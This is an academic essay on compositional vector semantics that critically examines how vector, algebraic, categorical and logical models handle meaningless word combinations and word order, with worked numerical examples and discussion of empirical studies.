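Some philosophers consider free combination a requirement for thought rather than a problem. In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* (2010) states it, anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for a reasonable range of other properties G and things b. Someone who can think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep must be able to think that the dog is asleep. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 predicates, the thinker must be capable of a million thoughts. The constraint is closely related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity.

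Evans limited the constraint to predicates that suit the kind of thing in question, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the number two is green. Camp argues that it should have no such limit. "Caesar is a prime number" has consequences, for example that Caesar is a number with no divisors except 1 and itself. Hearers rely on consequences like these to interpret "Life's but a walking shadow" as a metaphor, and Camp sees no good reason to deny that such sentences can be true or false. One could reply that drawing a conclusion doesn't require understanding, since anyone can infer from "Caesar is a blick" and "all blicks are blocks" that Caesar is a block.

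*The generality of particular thought*, however, criticizes two arguments for Evans's constraint and defends only a weaker version of it. *Varieties of the generality constraint* shows that arguments appealing to the constraint, or to systematicity, go wrong when writers don't say which version they mean.

The Generality Constraint is a kind of closure for subjects and predicates, since any subject may combine with any predicate. Smolensky's tensor products have this property, because any word's vector can multiply any role's vector. A model that left out every odd combination would meet the objection from free combination but, if Camp is right, would also leave out thoughts that people can have. A vector space still contains far more than even Camp's version of the constraint requires, such as a point for the sum of two names and a point for 0.3 of "green" minus twice "Tuesday".

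### Numbers that measure nothing

The remaining premise is that an adequate model has no representation for meaningless combinations. A stricter version is that a model shouldn't contain any points that stand for nothing.

Length is a good test of the stricter version. Laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, so real numbers represent lengths and addition represents joining. Most real numbers are not the length of any object. There may be no rod exactly √2 meters long, and no rod can be −3 meters long. Real numbers still represent length correctly, because each rod gets a number and the joined rods get the sum of their numbers. Faithful representation, as defined earlier, likewise does not require the map to reach every point.

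The stricter version also rules out far too many models. One can list all strings of words, shortest first, but no list contains all the real numbers, so any model that uses real numbers has more points than there are strings. A computer stores only finitely many values, but a vector of 300 numbers of 32 bits each can still take 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words has fewer than 2¹⁵⁷ strings of ten words. These models would therefore have points left over even if every string of words made sense.

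The analogy with length has two weaknesses, however. First, the rods are given in advance, and nobody tries to measure something that isn't a rod. A vector model assigns a vector to any string of words, so "chase of the" gets one in the same way as "dogs chase cats". One could apply the model only to meaningful strings, but this would require something outside the model to identify them. Second, every positive number is a possible length. We know what it would be for a rod to be √2 meters long even if no rod is, but it is unclear what it would be for a phrase to mean 0.3 of "green" minus twice "Tuesday".

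Leaving out the spare points can also leave no room for sentences that nobody has written yet. Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues' model starts from a collection that contains only the expressions found in a particular text. Each expression is linked to the longer ones that contain it, and each link has a probability. The collection contains nothing meaningless unless the text does, but it also leaves out every sentence that isn't in the text. Even the words on both sides of a gap, as in "dogs … cats", don't count as an expression, so the model needs further structure to find the most likely word for the gap.

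So a vector model may contain points without meanings. One can still make the weaker objection that the axioms of a vector space don't determine which points have meanings.

### Zero, negatives and large multiples

When phrases are combined by plain addition, the zero vector represents the empty string, but Clarke uses it to mark combinations without meaning. The two uses conflict because adding zero changes nothing, so a sentence containing a meaningless phrase would have the same vector as the sentence without it. The zero vector also has no cosine with any other vector, because computing one would require dividing by zero.

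In the toy table from the start, dog is (2, 2, 1). Its opposite, (−2, −2, −1), behaves more like "as unlike a dog as possible" than like "not a dog", which would be the natural reading of a negative vector. "Not a dog" should describe a cat well, but the opposite vector has a cosine of −0.84 with cat, compared with −0.71 with snake. It is further from cat than from snake because it points away from everything that resembles a dog.

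Twice the vector for dog is (4, 4, 2), which has a cosine of 1 with the original, so the two mean the same by that measure. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a vector's length is the strength of a feature, so the longer vector should mean something more strongly doglike. It is unclear on either reading what a thousand times the vector for dog would mean. When Gangloff steered language models toward mathematical concepts, the text became incoherent above a certain steering strength.

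One response is to give every point a meaning by definition. In *Assessing the Memory Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) call points that match a word "specific semantic points" and all others "abstract semantic points". Their example is a point between "good" and "excellent", which they take to mean good but not good enough to be excellent. That is plausible for two words on one scale, but they offer no test of whether a point between unrelated words, such as "banana" and "tax", means anything.

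Zhang and colleagues represent a sentence by the region containing every weighted average of its word vectors, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. For dogs = (2, 1), chase = (1, 3) and cats = (1, 2), this is the triangle with those corners. It contains (1.5, 1.5), halfway between dogs and cats, but excludes negatives and large multiples of the word vectors, such as (−2, −1) and (4, 2). The region also doesn't depend on word order, since "cats chase dogs" gives the same triangle.

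### Can a vector show that a phrase makes no sense?

The axioms don't distinguish meaningless points from meaningful ones, but vectors learned from text might. Vecchi, Baroni and Zamparelli (2011), in *(Linear) Maps of the Impossible*, tested this on adjective-noun pairs. They collected pairs that never occurred in about 2.8 billion words of text, and two of the researchers rated 3,000 of these as deviant, acceptable or in between. The two raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the study kept only pairs on which they agreed. That left 413 deviant phrases, such as "academic bladder" and "parliamentary potato", and 280 acceptable ones, such as "huge joystick" and "blind cook".

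They expected the composed vector of a deviant phrase to be shorter, to lie further from the noun's vector, and to have no close neighbors. With addition, deviant phrases had much shorter vectors and were further from their neighbors, but they were no further from the noun.

Vecchi and colleagues scaled every word vector to length 1 before adding, which explains the result for length. The squared length of the sum of two such vectors is 2 + 2c, where c is their cosine, so the sum has length 1.92 if the cosine is 0.84 and 1.41 if the vectors are at right angles. The length of the sum therefore measures only how similar the adjective and noun are. Words from the same field tend to make sense together, but one can measure their similarity without adding their vectors.

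Vecchi, Marelli and colleagues (2016), in *Spicy Adjectives and Nominal Donkeys*, repeated the work on a larger scale. They asked 898 people which phrase made more sense in each of about 115,000 pairs of new phrases. The table compares the two studies for phrase vectors made by addition. Accuracy is how often each cue alone predicted the person's choice. Always picking the second phrase would score 51.5%.

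| Cue | 2011: deviant phrases compared with acceptable ones | 2016: direction of the effect | 2016: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the phrase vector | Shorter | Shorter | 56.6% |
| Closeness to the noun | No clear difference | Further away | 56.6% |
| Density of the neighborhood | Sparser | Denser | 51.2% |

Among the cues that relied on composition, the best was the phrase's closeness to the noun, which scored 57.0% when the noun's vector was multiplied by a matrix for the adjective. A method that composes nothing, and only compares the noun with the nouns that usually follow the adjective, scored 56.4%. No cue could have reached 100%, since some pairs contained two equally odd phrases, but all these cues are weak.

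The density cue also reversed direction between the studies, though the two measured it slightly differently. Vecchi and colleagues suggest that the adjective dominates a deviant phrase. The nearest neighbors of "angry lamp", for example, were "shocked", "fearful", "angry" and "defiant". The researchers' space contained about 162 phrases per adjective and only 30 per noun, so a vector near an adjective has more neighbors. On this explanation, density depends on both the phrase's meaning and which phrases they put in the space.

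Their data also suggest that there is no sharp line between sense and nonsense. People rated "creative apprentice" high, "nuclear seating" in between and "careful dark" low. They accepted "warm garlic" and "warm discourse" but not "warm equation". For phrases like these, meaningfulness seems to come in degrees, which a continuous space can represent, whereas the objection assumes that a phrase either has a meaning or doesn't.

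### Points between sentences

Neural networks can also turn a vector back into words, so one can pick a point between the vectors of two sentences and see what text it produces. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2016 with an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then rebuilds the sentence from it. The points in between produced text that wasn't plausible English. They then trained a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to each sentence's vector and keeps the vectors close to a common center. Points near a sentence's vector then have to produce sensible sentences too, and the points between two sentences produced grammatical ones. Optimus, a larger system from 2020, used the same approach with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder.

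Whether a point between two sentences can be decoded into sensible text therefore depends on training, not on the vector space axioms. But fluent output is weak evidence that the point has a meaning of its own, because a good decoder writes fluent text from almost any vector. It would be stronger evidence if the decoded sentence shared some content with both of the original sentences.

### Averages that point nowhere in particular

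To steer a language model toward a behavior, researchers often take many questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. They record the model's activity for both answers, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences. Because vector spaces are closed under these operations, the result is always a vector, whether or not the model represents the behavior as a direction.

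If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each and so describes both well. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Adding this average to the model's activity moves it in a direction that matches neither difference well.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this explains why steering often fails. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, using 250 pairs of answers for each vector, and tested each on 500 other questions. When the differences between paired answers for a behavior pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions. For the behaviors that were hardest to steer, many differences were nearly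 perpendicular to their average.

A steering vector can also be stable without being useful. For most behaviors, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. More data gives a better estimate of the average, but it doesn't make the differences from individual pairs agree.

Braun found a second predictor of how easily a behavior can be steered. When the activity for the two kinds of answer is projected onto the steering direction, the two groups separate cleanly for behaviors that are easy to steer and overlap for the others. A classifier found other directions that separated the groups almost completely, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that the model represents those behaviors in some other way, because each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers and there were only 1,000 examples. In a space that large, some direction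 will separate almost any two groups of that size.

Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. For the same behavior, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard with the others. So several directions can have much the same effect, while others that researchers compute in the same way have hardly any. All the tests used multiple-choice questions on one model, so they don't show how often this happens when newer models write longer text.

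## Models that restrict which words may combine

The axioms of a vector space don't determine which combinations of words have meanings, so a model that rejects "chase of the" needs another source for that information. Some models use a body of text, and others use the rules of grammar or types from logic. Most of these models keep the vector space but don't join words by addition.

### A product that can be zero

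Clarke (2007), in *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language*, starts from an idealized body of text in which every possible document has a probability. A string's context is all the text before and after it in a document. A string's vector has one entry for each possible context, equal to the probability of the document formed by putting the string in that context.

Clarke's worked example uses letters, but words make it easier to follow. Suppose there are only three documents, "my cat sleeps here", "my dog sleeps here" and "my cat plays here", each with probability 1/3. These are some of the entries:

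| String | my … sleeps here | my … plays here | my … here |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| dog | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| cat sleeps | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| dog sleeps | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| cat plays | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| dog plays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clarke defines the product of two strings' vectors as the vector of the joined string, so cat × sleeps is the vector for "cat sleeps". The product depends on order. For example, sleeps × cat is zero because "sleeps cat" never occurs. Dog × plays is also zero, even though neither word's vector is zero.

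To multiply sums of vectors, Clarke requires the product to distribute over addition, so that a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. There may be several ways to write one vector as a sum of others, and Clarke proves that they all give the same product. If one string's vector is a weighted sum of other strings' vectors, the equation holds in every context, including those that begin with a particular next word, so it still holds after that word is added to the end of each string. The result is an algebra, a vector space with an associative product that distributes over addition.

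Distributivity limits how meanings can behave. In the table, the vector for "cat" is the vector for "dog" plus a remainder r, which has 1/3 under "my … plays here" and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

cat × plays = dog × plays + r × plays.

Since dog × plays is zero, the whole vector for "cat plays" comes from r. Cat × sleeps equals dog × sleeps, so r × sleeps is zero. With either verb, whatever "cat" and "dog" have in common contributes the same amount, possibly zero, to the phrase with "cat" and the phrase with "dog".

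Clarke applies this to "square" and "shape", which have some meaning in common because both can complete "He drew a …". "The box is shape" should get the zero vector, so the common part has to become zero after "The box is". "The box is square" must then get its vector from a separate part of "square", the part for its use as an adjective. Oddly, this leaves the adjective "square" and the noun "shape" with no component in common, even though "The box is square" describes the box's shape.

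In this model, addition represents alternatives. The vector for "square" is the sum of a noun part and an adjective part, in either order. The space is still closed under addition and contains points like r that belong to no word, but nobody has to interpret r as a combination of words.

The product also removes the conflict over the zero vector, which under plain addition can't both represent the empty string and mark nonsense. In Clarke's algebra the empty string is the unit, which leaves every vector unchanged under multiplication. Zero times anything is zero, so any longer string that contains a meaningless one also gets the zero vector. A nonsensical string can still have a nonzero vector if a text quotes it. Clarke's thesis contains "The box is shape", so that string has a context, and a nonzero vector, in any body of text that includes the thesis.

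The algebra answers both objections as long as the probabilities are right. But "dog plays" makes sense, and it gets the zero vector only because three documents are too few to include it. Real collections of text also leave out many sensible phrases, so Clarke assumes unlimited text and suggests estimating its probabilities with a statistical model. One model he suggests is Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which treats a document as a mixture of topics. It would bring both objections back, because it ignores word order, making "cats chase dogs" as probable as "dogs chase cats", and gives a positive probability to any string of known words. A modern language model is sensitive to order, but it too gives almost every string a positive probability. Nonsense would get a vector with very small entries, and so would a long sentence that is sensible but unusual.

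*A Context-theoretic Framework for Compositionality in Distributional Semantics* keeps the algebra but no longer requires the vectors to come from contexts, so many other models fit the definition, including matrix products and the tensor product of word vectors. A model that fits can exclude nonsense but doesn't have to. If big = (1, 3, 0) and cat = (0, 2, 3), their tensor product for "big cat" is (0, 2, 3, 0, 6, 9, 0, 0, 0), and "cat big" gives (0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 0, 3, 9, 0). The tensor product distinguishes the two orders, but it can't reject "cat big" because the tensor product of two nonzero vectors is never zero.

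### Grammatical types

A grammar can be used to check whether a sentence is well formed even if nobody has written it yet. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) combines word vectors with a grammar by Joachim Lambek, in which each word has a type. Nouns have type n and complete statements have type s. A transitive verb such as "chase" has type nʳ s nˡ, so it forms a statement when it has a noun on each side. A noun cancels an nʳ directly to its right or an nˡ directly to its left.

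"Dogs chase cats" reduces to a statement as follows:

1. The types in order are n (nʳ s nˡ) n.
2. "Dogs" cancels the nʳ, which leaves s nˡ n.
3. "Cats" cancels the nˡ, which leaves s.

The types for "dogs cats chase" are n n (nʳ s nˡ). "Cats" cancels the nʳ, leaving n s nˡ. Nothing more cancels because no noun follows the verb, so the string is not a sentence.

To compute meanings, Coecke and colleagues give each noun a vector and each transitive verb a three-way table of numbers, or tensor. One axis of the table is for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence. Wherever the grammar cancels two types, the model takes a dot product.

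Suppose sentence vectors have two entries. The tensor for "chase" then consists of two ordinary tables, one for each entry, with rows for the subject and columns for the object. Let them be (1, 2; 0, 1) and (1, 0; 1, 1), and let dogs = (2, 1) and cats = (1, 2) as before. For "dogs chase cats":

1. The subject combines the rows. Twice the top row plus once the bottom row gives (2, 5) from the first table and (3, 1) from the second.
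2. The object combines what is left. The dot products with (1, 2) are 2 + 10 = 12 and 3 + 2 = 5.

The sentence vector is (12, 5). For "cats chase dogs", the first step gives (1, 4) and (3, 2), and the second gives (6, 8). The two sentence vectors differ, and their cosine is 0.86.

The verb also determines whether order matters. If both of a verb's tables are symmetric, meaning they stay the same when rows and columns are exchanged, swapping the subject and object doesn't change the sentence vector. That is right for "met", since "Ray met Lu" and "Lu met Ray" describe the same event. Position tags can't make order matter for "chase" but not for "met".

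Every sentence vector has the same number of entries, so one can compare sentences with different structures. An earlier proposal by Clark and Stephen Pulman multiplied all the words and their roles together, so sentences of different lengths had vectors of different sizes. The later model's disadvantage is that its verbs need many numbers, 27 million for each transitive verb if noun and sentence vectors have 300 entries each.

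### Where the order comes from

This arithmetic doesn't determine which noun is the subject, because both noun vectors have two entries and so fit either slot. Coecke and colleagues describe the problem using category theory, where a category is a collection of objects and maps between them that can be chained. In the category of vector spaces, one can always exchange the two factors of a tensor product, and a slot on the left is no different from a slot on the right. They call this structure "too degenerate" to represent grammar on its own.

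Their solution is to pair each vector space with a grammatical type and to allow a map from one pair to another only if the grammar allows the corresponding reduction. The grammar links the first noun to the nʳ, and the linear map uses that noun's vector as the subject. Newer versions, such as the one in *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (2026), keep grammar and meaning in separate categories and connect them with a functor, a map that turns each step of a grammatical reduction into a linear operation.

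The model therefore answers the objection from word order with linear operations, but it gets the order from the grammar. It answers the objection from free combination only for strings that aren't sentences. The word vectors in "dogs cats chase" still have a tensor product, but no permitted map turns it into a sentence vector. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, so it does get a sentence vector. Excluding it would require dividing nouns into finer types, such as nouns for things that can sleep and nouns for things that can't.

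In one example from Coecke and colleagues, the zero vector represents falsehood, whereas in Clarke's model it represents nonsense. Each man and each woman has their own dimension, and a sentence vector has a single entry, which is 1 if the sentence is true. If "John likes Mary" is false, it gets the zero vector. An ungrammatical string has no sentence vector.

Ambiguous phrases cause a difficulty. Give "old" the type n nˡ, which makes a noun phrase from a noun on its right, and give "and" the type nʳ n nˡ. The types of "old men and women" are then

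n nˡ n nʳ n nˡ n,

and they reduce to n in two ways. "Men" can cancel the nˡ of "old", which gives (old men) and women, or the nʳ of "and", which gives old (men and women). Coecke and colleagues say that categories let them distinguish such readings. But their grammar records only whether one sequence of types reduces to another. Quigley (2026), in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*, points out that it therefore merges different analyses of the same string. To keep both readings, a model has to record which types cancelled each other as well as the fact that they cancelled.

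### The 2011 test

The 2010 paper left practical tests to later work. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, built verb tables from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. For each occurrence of a verb, they took the tensor product of its subject and object vectors, then added up the products. If "show" occurred only in "table show result" and "map show location", its table would be table ⊗ result + map ⊗ location.

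In their example, the entries for the context word "far" are 6.6 for "table", 7 for "result", 5.6 for "map" and 5.9 for "location". The cell in the verb's table with "far" for both subject and object is therefore 6.6 × 7 + 5.6 × 5.9 = 79.24. The verb's table isn't symmetric, since the cell with "far" for the subject and "room" for the object is 47.41, while the cell with the two words swapped is 232.66. They form the tensor product of the subject and object and multiply it entry by entry by the verb's table to get a sentence vector.

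The test used pairs of sentences with an ambiguous verb. "Map show location" is close in meaning to "map picture location", but "table show result" is not close to "table picture result". Twenty-five people rated the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 7. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh also used an earlier test by Mitchell and Lapata, in which each verb has only one noun. The figures are rank correlations with the human ratings.

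| Model | One noun and a verb | Subject, verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs compared alone, with no composition | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Addition | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Entry-by-entry multiplication | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Categorical model | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Agreement among the human raters | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The categorical model did best on the longer sentences. Its improvement over multiplication was statistically significant but small, and its score was far below the level of human agreement. Ignoring the nouns gave a score of 0.16, nearly as high as multiplication's.

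The sentences in each pair had the same subject and object and differed only in the verb, so no question required a model to tell "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh acknowledge that existing tests don't directly measure sensitivity to syntax. The gain may therefore come from describing the verb better, not from keeping track of who did what. In some experiments in Grefenstette's 2013 thesis, a simpler procedure that ignores some aspects of the verb's relation to its nouns did better than the original, which fits this explanation.

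The implementation also gave up one advantage of the theory, the ability to compare sentences like "dogs run" and "dogs chase cats" directly. Its sentence vectors had 2,000 entries when the verb had only a subject, but 2,000 × 2,000 when it also had an object.

### From sentences to circuits

Work on the approach continues, mostly on a small scale and often with the aim of using quantum computers, because the tensors are large and the parts of a quantum computer combine by tensor products. *Compositional Concept Generalization with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) applies the method to tasks that involve more than language and conjectures that quantum hardware will make the tensors easier to train.

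A successor called DisCoCirc treats a sentence as a process that changes the people and things it mentions. In a story such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", one wire represents Alice throughout the diagram, and each sentence is a box that acts on it. Boxes on the same wire act in sequence, so swapping them can change the result, as it should when one event follows another. Boxes that share no wires, such as those for two unrelated descriptions, can be swapped without changing the result. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) applies these circuits to English and to Urdu, which normally puts the verb last. It repeats an earlier suggestion that the circuits depend less on the particular language than ordinary grammar does.

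Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, tested DisCoCirc on short stories with questions. The vocabulary consists of people, objects and locations, whose wires have different types, and only compositions with matching types are allowed. If "grabbed" takes a person and an object, "the milk grabbed the park" has no diagram. Finer types like these can exclude category mistakes as well as bad grammar, at least where someone can list in advance what kind of thing each noun names. Duneau deliberately leaves out idioms, compound nouns and words whose meaning depends on context.

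Duneau built the same circuits with quantum components and with small neural networks, and tested both versions on stories unlike those used in training. The two scored within 5% of each other on productivity (longer stories) and substitutivity (replacing a word with an equivalent), but differed by at least 10% on systematicity (familiar words in new combinations). The neural version tended to fit its training stories too closely. Giving a model the right grammatical structure therefore didn't guarantee that its learned parts would work in new combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn had the same doubt about ordinary networks.

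### Vector logic

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic, also restricts which words may combine by assigning them types. The basic types are e, for entities such as Rex, and t, for the truth values true and false. A predicate like "barks" is a function from entities to truth values, so it can apply to Rex but not to another predicate. "Chases" takes two entities and returns a truth value.

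Quigley (2024), in *A Vector Logic for Extensional Formal Semantics*, argues that such a system fits inside vector spaces. The construction gives every entity its own dimension. With three entities, Rex is (1, 0, 0), Tom is (0, 1, 0) and Felix is (0, 0, 1). "True" is (1, 0) and "false" is (0, 1). If only Rex barks, the predicate "barks" is the matrix

(1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 1),

whose columns are the truth values for Rex, Tom and Felix. Applying it to Tom's vector picks out the second column, (0, 1), which means "false". The matrix (0, 1; 1, 0) swaps the two truth values and so represents "not".

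The matrix for "chases" has nine columns, one for each ordered pair of entities. "Rex chases Tom" and "Tom chases Rex" use different columns, so they can have different truth values. But if both are true, they get the same vector, (1, 0), like every other true sentence. Quigley's 2026 paper avoids this by giving a sentence a truth value in each possible world, so two sentences differ if there is a world in which only one of them is true. Sentences that are true in every world, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime", still have the same representation.

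These models use types to answer the objection from free combination. The space contains points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), halfway between Rex and Tom. "Barks" maps this point to (0.5, 0.5), which is neither true nor false. Quigley accepts that most points have no meaning and confines meanings to the vectors that come from the original logical model. The types exclude the same combinations as they did without vectors, so "the number two is green" still gets a meaning.

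The theorem behind the construction is that any function from one set to another becomes a linear map if every member of the first set has its own dimension, because one can choose each column of the matrix freely. This also applies to functions on predicates, but the number of dimensions grows very quickly with the number of entities. Three entities allow 8 different predicates, which would need 8 dimensions, and a hundred entities allow about 10³⁰.

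A more compact method uses the matrix of the predicate itself, which has 200 numbers for 100 entities. The 2026 paper proves which operations on predicates remain linear with this method. Suppose Rex and Fido are the only dogs. Let r be 1 if a predicate is true of Rex and 0 otherwise, and define f the same way for Fido. A linear operation on the predicate's matrix can only give a result of the form αr + βf + γ. For "every dog barks", the result must be 0 when neither barks, so γ = 0. It must also be 0 when only Rex barks, so α = 0, and when only Fido barks, so β = 0. The formula then gives 0 when both bark, but it should give 1.

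"Rex barks" is linear, since its truth value is r, and so is "Rex doesn't bark", which is 1 − r. Quigley proves that on a finite set of entities, operations of this kind are the only linear ones, apart from constants. For "every" and "some", a linear operation can count the dogs that bark, but a further, nonlinear step has to check whether the count reaches the total for "every", or is above zero for "some". "Must" and "believes" work the same way, with possible worlds in place of dogs. Everyday words like "every" therefore need the nonlinear step that Widdows and colleagues hoped to avoid, unless the model uses the enormous spaces.

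The construction in Quigley's first paper uses no information about how people use words, although the paper describes its result as a match between formal semantics and the vectors that come from word use. The vectors for any two entities are at right angles, so Rex is no more like Fido than like a teapot. The 2026 paper is more careful, calling the encoding compatible with learned word vectors but distinct from them. It says that whether learned vectors can represent a given vocabulary exactly depends on their geometry.

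Linear predicates can fail when the vectors have few dimensions. Suppose learned vectors put Rex at (2, 1), Tom at (1, 2) and Fido at (1.5, 1.5), halfway between them. A linear map that sends Rex to "true" and Tom to "false" must send Fido to the point halfway between "true" and "false", whether or not Fido barks. Learned vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so many of them are linear combinations of others. Quigley proves that some vector space can hold the meanings of a typed logic, but the proof does not establish whether the spaces that neural networks learn do so.

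### Categories made from a text

In 2022, Tai-Danae Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos proposed representing a text as a category, a collection of expressions linked by maps, instead of a vector space. Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues start from the same category. In the three documents about pets, "cat" occurs twice and "cat sleeps" once, so the map from "cat" to "cat sleeps" has probability 1/2. The category has no addition, so it keeps word order and contains no meaningless sums.

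The category has no maps between different expressions of the same length, so it can't compare "cat" with "dog". To compare two words v and w, Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues compute, for each expression g in the text, the probability of g given v divided by the probability of g given w. They take the smallest ratio, or 1 if every ratio is larger, and interpret it as the likelihood that the words are interchangeable.

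As written, the formula gives 0 for any two different words, because one of the expressions g is w itself, which has probability 1 given w and 0 given v. The comparison can also be limited to expressions of a certain length, but the result is still 0 if any of these contains w without v. For example, including "my dog sleeps" makes the similarity of "dog" and "cat" 0 because it doesn't contain "cat", although it is the kind of context that shows how similar the two words are.

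Their definition of a semantic space doesn't depend on this formula. Within their larger category of sets of expressions, a semantic space is any table that gives a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of words in the text, such as a table of how often words occur near each other. The table has no dimensions to choose and no way to add two words. But it contains only words, so it has no entry for "dogs chase cats" and can't distinguish it from "cats chase dogs".

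They handle longer expressions with a separate operation that joins two sets of expressions. The result contains every expression in the text that consists of a member of the first set followed directly by a member of the second. In the pet documents, joining {cat} to {sleeps, plays} gives {cat sleeps, cat plays}, but joining {sleeps} to {cat} gives the empty set, so order matters.

When they find nothing, they set the result to the unit, a set that contains only an end-of-text marker. The unit behaves like the empty string and changes nothing that it joins. This makes the result depend on grouping. Take {dog}, {plays} and {here, sleeps}:

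- "Dog plays" isn't in the text, so {dog} joined to {plays} is the unit. Joining the unit to {here, sleeps} gives {here, sleeps}.
- {plays} joined to {here, sleeps} is {plays here}. "Dog plays here" isn't in the text, so joining {dog} to this gives the unit.

One grouping leaves two expressions and the other leaves only the marker, so the operation isn't associative, although they state that it is. Using the empty set for a failed combination would solve the problem, because joining anything to the empty set gives the empty set. It would act like the zero vector in Clarke's algebra, where a failed combination differs from the empty string.

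Even with this correction, the operation rejects the sensible phrase "dog plays here" and nearly every new sentence. Clarke's model has the same problem, but Clarke avoids it by assuming unlimited text. Lambek's grammar avoids it by using rules for word types instead of a list of strings. Answering the objection from free combination requires a way to tell new sentences from new nonsense, which a list of old sentences can't provide.

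Fabregat-Hernández and colleagues then return to vectors. They define a word embedding as a way of turning a semantic space into points, and they relate two popular methods, GloVe and word2vec, to multidimensional scaling. That technique starts from a table of distances and places points so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible, much as one could draw a map from a table of distances between cities. For GloVe, the distance between words i and k is

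√log(PᵢᵢPₖₖ / PᵢₖPₖᵢ),

where Pᵢₖ is the probability of finding word k near word i. The more often two words occur together, the shorter the distance.

The formula works only if words occur near themselves often enough. Suppose "New" and "York" each have probability 0.05 of occurring near the other and 0.01 of occurring near another copy of themselves. The fraction is then 0.0001 / 0.0025 = 0.04, and its logarithm is negative, so the formula gives no distance.

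They state as a theorem that GloVe and word2vec are equivalent to multidimensional scaling. For GloVe, the proof assumes that minimizing the total error is the same as minimizing the error for each pair of words. That is true only if some arrangement fits all the pairs exactly. Otherwise, reducing the error for one pair can increase it for another, and the best arrangement depends on how much weight each pair has. If a single number has to approximate both 0 and 1, the best choice by squared error is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.25 if the 0 counts three times as much. GloVe does weight its pairs, and with a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words it can't normally fit them all exactly. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and real embeddings may differ from it.

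In this account, only the distances between the points are meaningful, and the sum of two word vectors means no more than the sum of two cities' coordinates on a map. Neither objection applies to vectors used this way, but the vectors no longer represent phrases or sentences.
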